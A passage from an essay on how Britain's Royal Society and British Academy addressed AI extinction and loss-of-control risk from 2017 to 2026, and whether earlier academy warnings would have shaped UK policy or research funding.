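One useful study would ask people, preferably officials, to read about extinction and then divide a fixed budget between risks. Another would compare what research funders and regulators spent on bias, privacy and jobs before and after 2023. Until someone does such studies, the fear of crowding out other work is a fair reason for an academy to keep a discussion of extinction short, but a poor reason to omit it, because a page or two would take very little from that work.

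### What the academies have done since 2023

Both academies became more willing to mention existential risk after ChatGPT, but they still gave most of their effort to other subjects. The Royal Society's *Science x AI Safety* (2023) announced the official workshop that the Society held with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in October 2023 to identify AI risks across scientific fields. The Society also hosted a panel on short-, medium- and long-term risks, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy lists a possible "existential threat" among the public concerns behind the panel. In an exercise that month, postgraduate students got a freely available language model to produce false scientific claims about climate change and Covid-19 within a few hours.

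Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the government's AI Safety Institute at the Society's building before the Bletchley summit. Afterwards Sir Adrian Smith, the Society's president, acknowledged in a Royal Society article that some of its fellows had warned of existential risk. He did not discuss their arguments, and he thought the reality might not quite match science fiction.

In the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, the four national academies, including those for engineering and medicine, called for systems to deal with both immediate effects and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". This went further than the joint reports of 2017 and 2018, but the academies stressed near-term risks because these could "erode trust and hinder adoption" of useful technology. The Royal Society had given much the same reason in 2017 when it warned of a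 public backlash.

The Society's next large project was about how AI changes scientific research. Areeq Chowdhury presented it for the Society in October 2024 in *Science in the age of AI*. He listed a chapter on research ethics and AI safety among its five main themes, and said the evidence included more than 30 interviews, five roundtables and two workshops on AI safety. The Society continued with the same theme in *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025), published with the US National Academy of Sciences.

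The Royal Society's closest recent involvement with long-term risk may be its review of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of advanced AI, though reviewing a report does not mean endorsing it. The report also lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the academies once expected to look further ahead, as a reviewer. The Society's *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is about how the Society itself will use the technology.

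The British Academy held a panel on AI and good work in October 2023, and another in February 2025 on how the humanities and social sciences could help in "aligning AI with the public interest". The Academy used "aligning" for a broader social aim, in keeping with the 2017 principle of human flourishing, whereas AI researchers usually use it to mean getting a system to do what its makers intend. The Academy also supports fellowships on responsible AI in government, as the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh academics help expand responsible AI fellowship programme in UK Government* describes.

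Neither academy appears to have published a position of its own on superintelligence or loss of control in 2025 or 2026, or to have explained why it said so little before 2021. Smith's remark about hype comes closest to an explanation, but he was writing about the debate in 2023, and the people who planned the machine learning project in 2015 may have had a different reason.

### Whether an academy report would have changed anything

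The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is the best evidence that the academies might have influenced policy on long-term AI risk, because they very probably helped to bring it about. If so, ministers listened to academies about AI, at least when the proposal suited them and a department could act on it.

The best evidence that an earlier warning from an academy would not have changed policy comes from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had warned about AI with Hawking in 2014. According to The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’*, he said in May 2023 that the Foreign Office had consulted many people and judged loss of control plausible and extremely significant. The government then chose light regulation anyway. If ministers set aside a warning from their own officials when ChatGPT was already in use, they would hardly have acted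 on one from an academy in 2017. This is Russell's account alone, and the Foreign Office's analysis would show how firmly officials made the point.

The government changed course within months, and by November 2023 it had held the Bletchley summit and promised the AI Safety Institute. Expert analysis had not persuaded ministers, but public alarm and AI systems that anyone could try seem to have done so, and neither was available in 2017.

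But a report could have been useful without persuading ministers. Funding bodies and universities also read the Society's recommendations, and the Society awards grants itself. One per cent of its recent spending on research grants, or over £1 million a year, could have paid for several researchers to work on the control problem from 2017. Some of them would probably have been available to advise the government when it suddenly needed specialists in 2023.

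Price has argued that academies have a particular duty here. In *Big bang, low bar*, published in a Royal Society journal, Price (2024) maintained that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. He concluded that anyone who wants to set AI risk aside needs an extremely strong case, and that academies could "stand back from the noise" and remind both sides of this.

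His standard is too strict for deciding what to ban, since hardly anyone could show that a new technology was that safe, but it works better for deciding what to investigate. Using it that way didn't require knowledge of later events. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey, published in 2018, in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The academies could have asked researchers the same question a year or two earlier.

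In September 2026, King Charles III told AI executives that there was an urgent need to consider AI's "existential dangers" in the wrong hands. His concern was misuse rather than loss of control. As Prince of Wales, he had spoken about nanotechnology in the year the government commissioned a study of it. The government does not appear to have asked the academies for a similar study of AI.

The mathematicians who wrote to Nurse that month wanted the Society to tell government and the media, without waiting for such a request, that the pace of AI development was an emergency. Times Higher Education reported that almost 200 researchers soon signed the letter. The Society does not appear to have replied in public by early October. If it does what they asked, or if ministers respond to the Alan Turing Institute's warning, we will learn how much influence such advice has in 2026. That would still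 be an imperfect guide to 2017, when there had been no incident like the one at Hugging Face and few people outside the field had used a capable AI system.
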